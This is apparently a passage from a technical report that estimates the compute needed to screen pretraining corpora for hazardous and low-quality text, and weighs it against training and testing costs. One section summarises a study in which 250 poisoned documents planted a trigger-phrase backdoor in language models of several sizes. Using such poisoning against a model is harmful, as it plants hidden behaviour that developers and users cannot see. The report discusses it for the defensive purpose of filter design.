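Leaving the text a model writes during training unscreened may be reasonable when the model learned from a filtered corpus and works from harmless prompts, since most of what it writes comes from what it already knows. This is less reasonable if the model can search the web during training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

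Synthetic pretraining data also adds to both the numerator and the denominator of the share. The table gives the share for a 7-billion-parameter model that gets half its tokens from web pages and half from rewrites of those pages, each as long as the original. The denominator includes the compute used to generate the rewrites, following the European Commission's guidelines for non-public synthetic data. All figures are this report's calculations for the 0.4-billion-parameter classifier.

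| Model that writes the synthetic half | Classifier reads both halves | Classifier reads only the web pages |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion active parameters | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 70 billion active parameters | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Without the generation compute, screening both the web pages and the generator's output would take 1.9% of the total. A large generator therefore lowers screening's share mainly by raising the total compute. Screening only the web pages halves the share again, but a generator trained on unfiltered text can add hazardous details that the source page lacked. In that case, screening its output as well is worth the compute.

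Synthetic documents that serve to train the classifier, as in *Deep Ignorance*, belong in the numerator.

### Do larger models need better filters?

Screening's share of compute falls as models grow, assuming that a classifier good enough for a small model is also good enough for a large one. A classifier with fixed recall misses a fixed fraction of the hazardous text, so the number of missed documents grows with the corpus. This is a problem if what a model learns from hazardous documents depends on how many it sees rather than on the fraction of the corpus they make up.

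*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found in a well-controlled experiment that the number of poisoned documents determined whether a model learned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in documents that taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

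If hazardous knowledge worked the same way, no existing classifier would be adequate. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. If 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were hazardous, a filter would need a recall of 99.997% to let through no more than 420,000 hazardous tokens (own calculation). The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in the team's tests. For a corpus ten times as large, the filter's miss rate would have to be ten times lower.

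A backdoor is unusually easy to learn because all 250 documents teach the same response to the same rare phrase. Knowing how to produce a pathogen involves many separate facts, and each document the classifier misses probably contains only a few of them. Souly and colleagues did not test this kind of knowledge, so their result is better read as a worst case than a forecast.

Mohri and colleagues provide a weaker reason for concern. They added web pages with shuffled words to the training data. The pages made a 15-million-parameter model worse, but most of the mixtures eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model. Larger models can evidently learn from text that smaller ones can't use, which might include the fragments a filter leaves behind.

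Direct tests of filtering suggest the opposite. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the gap in medical ability between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. It widened even though the largest model must have seen far more medical tokens that the filter missed than the smallest did (own calculation). The filter's labels disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and the largest model trained on roughly 30 times as much text as the smallest.

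Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the range to 5 billion parameters. They trained on general text plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. They measured how much a filtered model had learned about a removed subject by finding the fraction of an unfiltered model's training needed to reach the same loss on that subject. This fraction fell as the models grew. They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned that, and more of its further progress depends on the subject matter the filter removed.

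The labels in this test were correct by construction, because Roland and colleagues sorted the documents by source. In a separate test at 800 million parameters, they labelled only half of the documents meant for removal and left the rest in. The filtered model ended with the same loss on the removed subjects as the unfiltered model had 85% of the way through training, so a filter with 50% recall achieved little. The team didn't repeat this test at other sizes, so it can't show whether missed documents do more damage in larger models. In the main test, they did only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

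Protein models show the same trend. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36% as much accuracy on this test as the unfiltered ones, but 99% as much on non-viral proteins. The team identified the viruses from a database, so this too is evidence about nearly perfect labels. Even a successful filter has limits, since retraining the largest model on the removed proteins restored its performance for at most $79 of GPU time.

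There is no measured trend for hazard filtering beyond 5 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues filtered successfully at 6.9 billion, but they tested no other size. Casper and colleagues note that the filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was reportedly ineffective, and they consider it unclear whether larger models that learn from fewer examples need more extensive filtering. The gpt-oss result may be due more to that particular filter than to model size. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn dangerous abilities from the few samples the filter misses. Glarou and Jaggi, whose largest model has 1 billion parameters, decline to extend their results to larger ones.

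Even if recall has to rise, the compute for it need not rise as fast as training compute. The simplest way to catch more is to lower the threshold and accept the loss of more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that larger models cope better with this loss because they can learn the harmless subjects from the text that remains. A developer who can't spare the harmless text can send the extra flagged documents to a judge. In the earlier example with a 70-billion-parameter judge, this brought the share to 17% for an 8-billion-parameter model. For a 405-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus, the share would be 0.33% (own calculation).

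Stronger labellers are affordable as well. Suppose the labeller is always as large as the model in training. Its size then cancels out of the ratio, leaving

labelling share = tokens labelled / (3 × tokens trained on)

A sample like the one Penedo and colleagues used has about 660 million tokens, including prompts and answers. If the labeller is as large as the model being trained, labelling that sample takes 0.0015% of the compute needed to train on a 15-trillion-token corpus (own calculation). Label quality is a harder problem. Rathi and Radford took their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the most capable model in existence has no such labeller. Their experiments offer some reassurance for token-level filters, because a classifier built on a pair of 224-million-parameter models learned from the labels of a much smaller pair and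 became more accurate than its teacher. The same approach failed for classifiers that score whole documents.

A larger model also allows a larger classifier for the same share of training compute. If a developer allots 1% of training compute to a full pass over the corpus, the classifier can have 0.2 billion parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model and 12 billion for a 405-billion-parameter model (own calculations). The 12-billion-parameter classifier would be about 30 times the size of ModernBERT-large. Published tests give no evidence that a hazard classifier needs to grow that much, but none has yet used a model large enough to settle the question.

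## Which costs and savings lie outside the pass?

The largest use of compute that a single-pass figure leaves out is training models solely to test whether a filter works. In both projects with usable figures, training these models took more than ten times as many GPU-hours as the pass.

### Models trained to test a filter

Penedo and colleagues used 80,000 H100-hours on comparison models, against 6,000 on the FineWeb-Edu pass. They trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters for each version of the data, each on a different random sample, because a single run is too noisy to reveal a small improvement. A short run of 28 billion tokens takes about 200 GPU-hours, and a long run of 350 billion takes about 2,500 (own calculations, at 40% utilisation). They used short runs to test 16 simple rules, such as a minimum share of lines that end in punctuation. If they trained two models per rule,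 these tests took about 6,500 GPU-hours, more than the FineWeb-Edu pass, although applying the rules takes almost no compute.

O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. Judging by the models they released, they did four pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens and eight versions of the final 50-billion-token phase. Together these take about 68,000 GPU-hours, 24 times the 2,880 GPU-hours of the filtering run (own calculations). At $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost only $136,000, so the contract probably also covered failed or unreleased runs, idle machines or a higher hourly price. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the GPUs for developing the filters.

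Those models were the point of the research, so it would be unfair to count all of their compute as screening. But even if one of them counts as the product, training the others took 3.4 times as many GPU-hours as training that one. The same tests would have added only 0.17% to the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about as much as an efficient pass over its corpus (own calculations).

Hazard filters are harder than quality filters to test on small models, because a model has to know something about a subject before anyone can see that filtering has removed that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their unfiltered model until it answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. A developer can get some evidence from much smaller models by measuring how well they predict hazardous text, as Rathi and Radford did with medical text, but this is a less direct measure of what a user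 could get out of the model.

Sharing early training also saves compute. The eight final-phase versions branched from four pretraining runs, which nearly halved the GPU-hours compared with training eight models from scratch (own calculation). This method can compare filters on the final phase but can't test a filter on the earlier text, because the model has already learned from that text.

After training, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text to test whether the knowledge would return. One such attack takes about 5% as many FLOP as the whole screen (own calculation). They also used labelled papers and exam questions that others had made. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and tests, over 30 times the $5,760 estimated for the filtering run.

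### When the crawl or the definition changes

Screening a new crawl adds little to the total cost. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens come from 96 snapshots, so an average snapshot has about 156 billion tokens and takes about 62 GPU-hours, or $125, to score at the FineWeb-Edu speed (own calculations). Changing the definition of a hazard can cost far more, because the developer may have to run the classifier over all 96 snapshots again.

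How much of the text needs another reading depends on what changed:

- If only the threshold moves, stored scores are enough.
- If the new definition lies inside the old one, the classifier needs to read only the documents that the old screen flagged.
- If the definition grows to cover a new subject, old scores don't help much. In a two-stage screen, most documents have no classifier score at all, because the blocklist never escalated them.

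Storing encoder vectors saves compute when screening for some new subjects. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes a network with 73 million parameters that takes such vectors as input and assigns labels in 14 categories. The developers computed the vectors once for tens of billions of documents and can now score and evaluate a new filter in hours instead of days. Running the small network on a stored vector takes about 0.05% of the FLOP needed to re-encode the first 512 tokens (own calculation, for an encoder with 24 layers and a width of 1,024).

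The small network matched the reference labels less often than a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that read the text. The gap averaged 7.5% and ranged from 2.1% for how time-bound a page is to 17.4% for detailed document type, which depends more on the whole text.

Reusing an encoder's vectors can also limit accuracy. Messmer and colleagues chose not to fine-tune their encoder so that they could reuse its vectors for different methods, but fine-tuning brought some of the largest gains in the tests of harmful-content classifiers. A developer could keep general vectors to find candidate documents on a new subject, then fine-tune a second encoder that reads only those candidates in full.

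Storage also costs money. A vector of 768 numbers at 2 bytes each takes 1.5 kilobytes, so FineWeb's roughly 18 billion documents need 28 terabytes. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, that is about $550 a month. After 22 months, storage has cost as much as repeating the $12,000 pass, so the vectors are worth keeping only if someone will use them. A single 2-byte score per document takes 36 gigabytes and costs less than $1 a month, so scores are always worth keeping (own calculations).

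Labels can also be stored and reused. According to *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, assembling a new subject collection takes hours to days with stored labels, compared with weeks to months for training a dedicated classifier in repeated rounds. In its example, a researcher can write the query for a chemistry corpus in under 15 minutes.

Screening a corpus again doesn't change models already trained on the old selection. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 470,000 GPU-hours, nearly 80 times as many as the FineWeb-Edu pass. A mistake in the definition therefore takes much less compute to correct if it is found before training.

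### Harmless text lost

About 89% of the web documents that the biology blocklist flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues removed every flagged document in the versions without a second stage. This discarded between 37 and 78 billion harmless tokens out of 500 billion, depending on how long the flagged documents were (own calculation).

They made up the shortfall by repeating other text, so the training compute stayed the same. Each remaining document appeared about 1.1 to 1.2 times on average (own calculation). In the final phase, they instead replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist had escalated and ModernBERT had cleared, which kept the proportion of scientific text about the same.

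The damage to general performance was too small to measure reliably. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on four general benchmarks, and the model filtered with only the blocklist in both phases averaged 55.5%. Using ModernBERT in the final phase raised the average to 57.9%, but most of that gain came from one benchmark. The team warns that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. For example, an average over general subjects would barely change if the model got worse at ordinary virology.

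At larger scale, the compute needed to replace wrongly removed text depends on whether similar text is available. In the earlier base-rate example, a classifier wrongly removed 150 billion harmless tokens from a corpus of 15 trillion. Scoring that much new web text takes about 60 GPU-hours at the FineWeb-Edu speed, but few of the new pages will be about virology. A developer could instead use a 70-billion-parameter model to generate 150 billion tokens on the missing subjects. That takes 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, nearly twice what a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier needs to score the entire corpus (own calculations).

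A judge model the same size as the generator could process the wrongly removed text with the same number of FLOP as generating replacements, and in much less GPU time, because models process text faster than they generate it. Where specialist text is scarce, it therefore makes more sense to recover real documents than to generate new ones.

### One reading for several purposes

Besides reusing a screened corpus for several models, a developer can get quality and hazard scores from a single pass over the text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes three classifiers that all use vectors from one encoder. They score educational value, science and technology content, and toxicity, and every document in the published corpus has all three scores.

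Deriving a hazard score from a quality encoder's vectors would add almost no compute to the pass, but if the encoder reads only part of each page, the score would reflect only that part.

The other way to save is to run the hazard screen last, on only the text that the quality filter keeps. A separate 0.4-billion-parameter classifier could screen all of FineWeb-Edu in about 4,200 GPU-hours at 7% utilisation, compared with 48,000 for the whole of FineWeb (own calculations). That is less than the quality pass took, and the developer can fine-tune the hazard classifier and run it on whole documents. If the developer later lowers the quality threshold, the pages this brings back will not have been screened for hazards, and screening them will use up some of the saving.

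### Why quality filtering can pay for itself

A quality filter can reduce the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given level of performance. This can save more compute in training than was used to select the data.

*CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports both the costs and the savings outside the pass. The team trained a model with 150 million parameters on general web text and fine-tuned a copy on a small sample of the text they wanted, such as books. They scored the candidate documents with both models and kept those to which the fine-tuned copy assigned a much higher probability than the original did. They then trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on the selection.

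The table gives costs in billions of small-model forward passes, each over one token. A training step counts as three forward passes, and a large-model pass counts as 5.5 small-model passes. In both cases the team kept one candidate in 16. We calculated the rows for separate steps from the team's formula.

| Step | Books | Eight question-answering tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training the first small model | 9 | 9 |
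| Scoring the candidates with both small models | 48 | 96 |
| Training the large model on the selection | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 82 | 155 |
| Training the large model on 25 billion random tokens, with similar results | 413 | 413 |

For books, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used 2.3 times as much compute to select the text as to train on it (own calculation), which is a screening share of 230% by the measure used for hazard screens. They still cut the total compute by a factor of five.

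Yin and Rush found the opposite for many methods in the same year, because those methods used selection models that were too large. They fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. If the selecting model is as large as the one being trained, scoring every candidate by its perplexity takes a third of the compute of training on all of them. At that size, a method that computes gradients takes at least as much compute as training on all the candidates once, so it can't save any.

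With a 7-billion-parameter selector, simple word matching and small embedding models gave the best results for the compute used when the trained model had 7 or 13 billion parameters. Methods that need more compute came out ahead only at 70 billion. Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model has to be about 5 times as large as the selector for perplexity methods to justify their compute, and 10 times for gradient methods. Reusing the selection work also helps, but one set of gradient computations had to serve 10 tasks to match the methods that need less compute, and 20 to beat them. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) concludes that compute-intensive selection is justified only if enough training follows to amortize it.

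The FineWeb-Edu classifier easily meets that condition. Penedo and colleagues report that a 1.71-billion-parameter model reached 33.6% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, after training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. A similar score took 300 billion tokens of Matrix, another web corpus. Training on FineWeb-Edu therefore saves about 1,900 GPU-hours. The classifier has to score about 440 billion tokens to find 38 billion educational ones, which takes 175 GPU-hours. Training a little over three such models would save as much compute as the full 6,000-GPU-hour pass uses (own calculations). This is a favourable case, since it rests on one benchmark of the kind that educational text improves most.

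Hazard screening offers no such return, because the developer replaces the removed text and trains on as many tokens as before. If performance were all that mattered, as in Yin and Rush's budget, the best amount to spend on screening would be zero. The benefit is a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The compute needed for hazard screening is better compared with what other safeguards require than with savings in training.

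### If developers stop discarding low-quality text

Quality filtering is worthwhile when compute is scarcer than text. Mohri and colleagues tested the opposite case in May 2026 and found that large models do better without any of the five filters if they train for long enough. The compute needed to reach that point rises quickly with the size of the sample. A 1-billion-parameter model had to train on a sample of 670 million unfiltered tokens about once to overtake the best result with a standard set of filtering rules, but it had to train on a sample of 10 billion about ten times.

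Their estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP for the full crawl extrapolates this trend from samples less than a ten-thousandth as large. It assumes dense models and excludes later stages of training. A forecast they cite expects training runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a tenth of that amount. Quality filters will therefore remain useful for some time, though developers may loosen them as compute grows.

Large models do better with unfiltered text because they learn from pages that a quality filter would discard. They would presumably also learn from any hazardous pages among those, so the result is not an argument against hazard screening.

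The table shows how much more work a hazard screen would involve without quality filters, for a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier with the error rates of the base-rate example. All figures are this report's own calculations, which assume that hazardous text makes up 0.1% of what passes the filters and 0.01% of what they discard. The second rate is a guess based on quality filters' tendency to favour academic writing.

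| | Text left by the DCLM filters | Whole crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to read | 5 trillion | 240 trillion |
| GPU-hours at 7% utilisation | 16,000 | 770,000 |
| Hazardous tokens missed | 0.25 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Harmless tokens removed | 50 billion | 2,400 billion |
| Precision | 8.7% | 1.1% |

The pass takes 48 times as many GPU-hours, but its share of training compute stays the same if the model trains on everything the classifier reads. The loss of harmless text is a bigger problem, because the classifier would wrongly remove almost half as many tokens as the DCLM filters now keep, and the developer has just decided that such text is worth having. A 70-billion-parameter judge could check all the flagged text using 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is nearly twice the compute for the first pass but less than 0.1% of the compute for the largest known training run (own calculations).

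More compute won't catch the hazardous text that the first classifier misses unless it is used for a better classifier. Only 28% of the unfiltered crawl's tokens pass the English filter that Mohri and colleagues used, so a blocklist of English terms would also miss hazardous documents in most other languages. The classifier would need labelled examples in those languages, as well as examples of the spam, menus and broken pages that earlier steps now remove.
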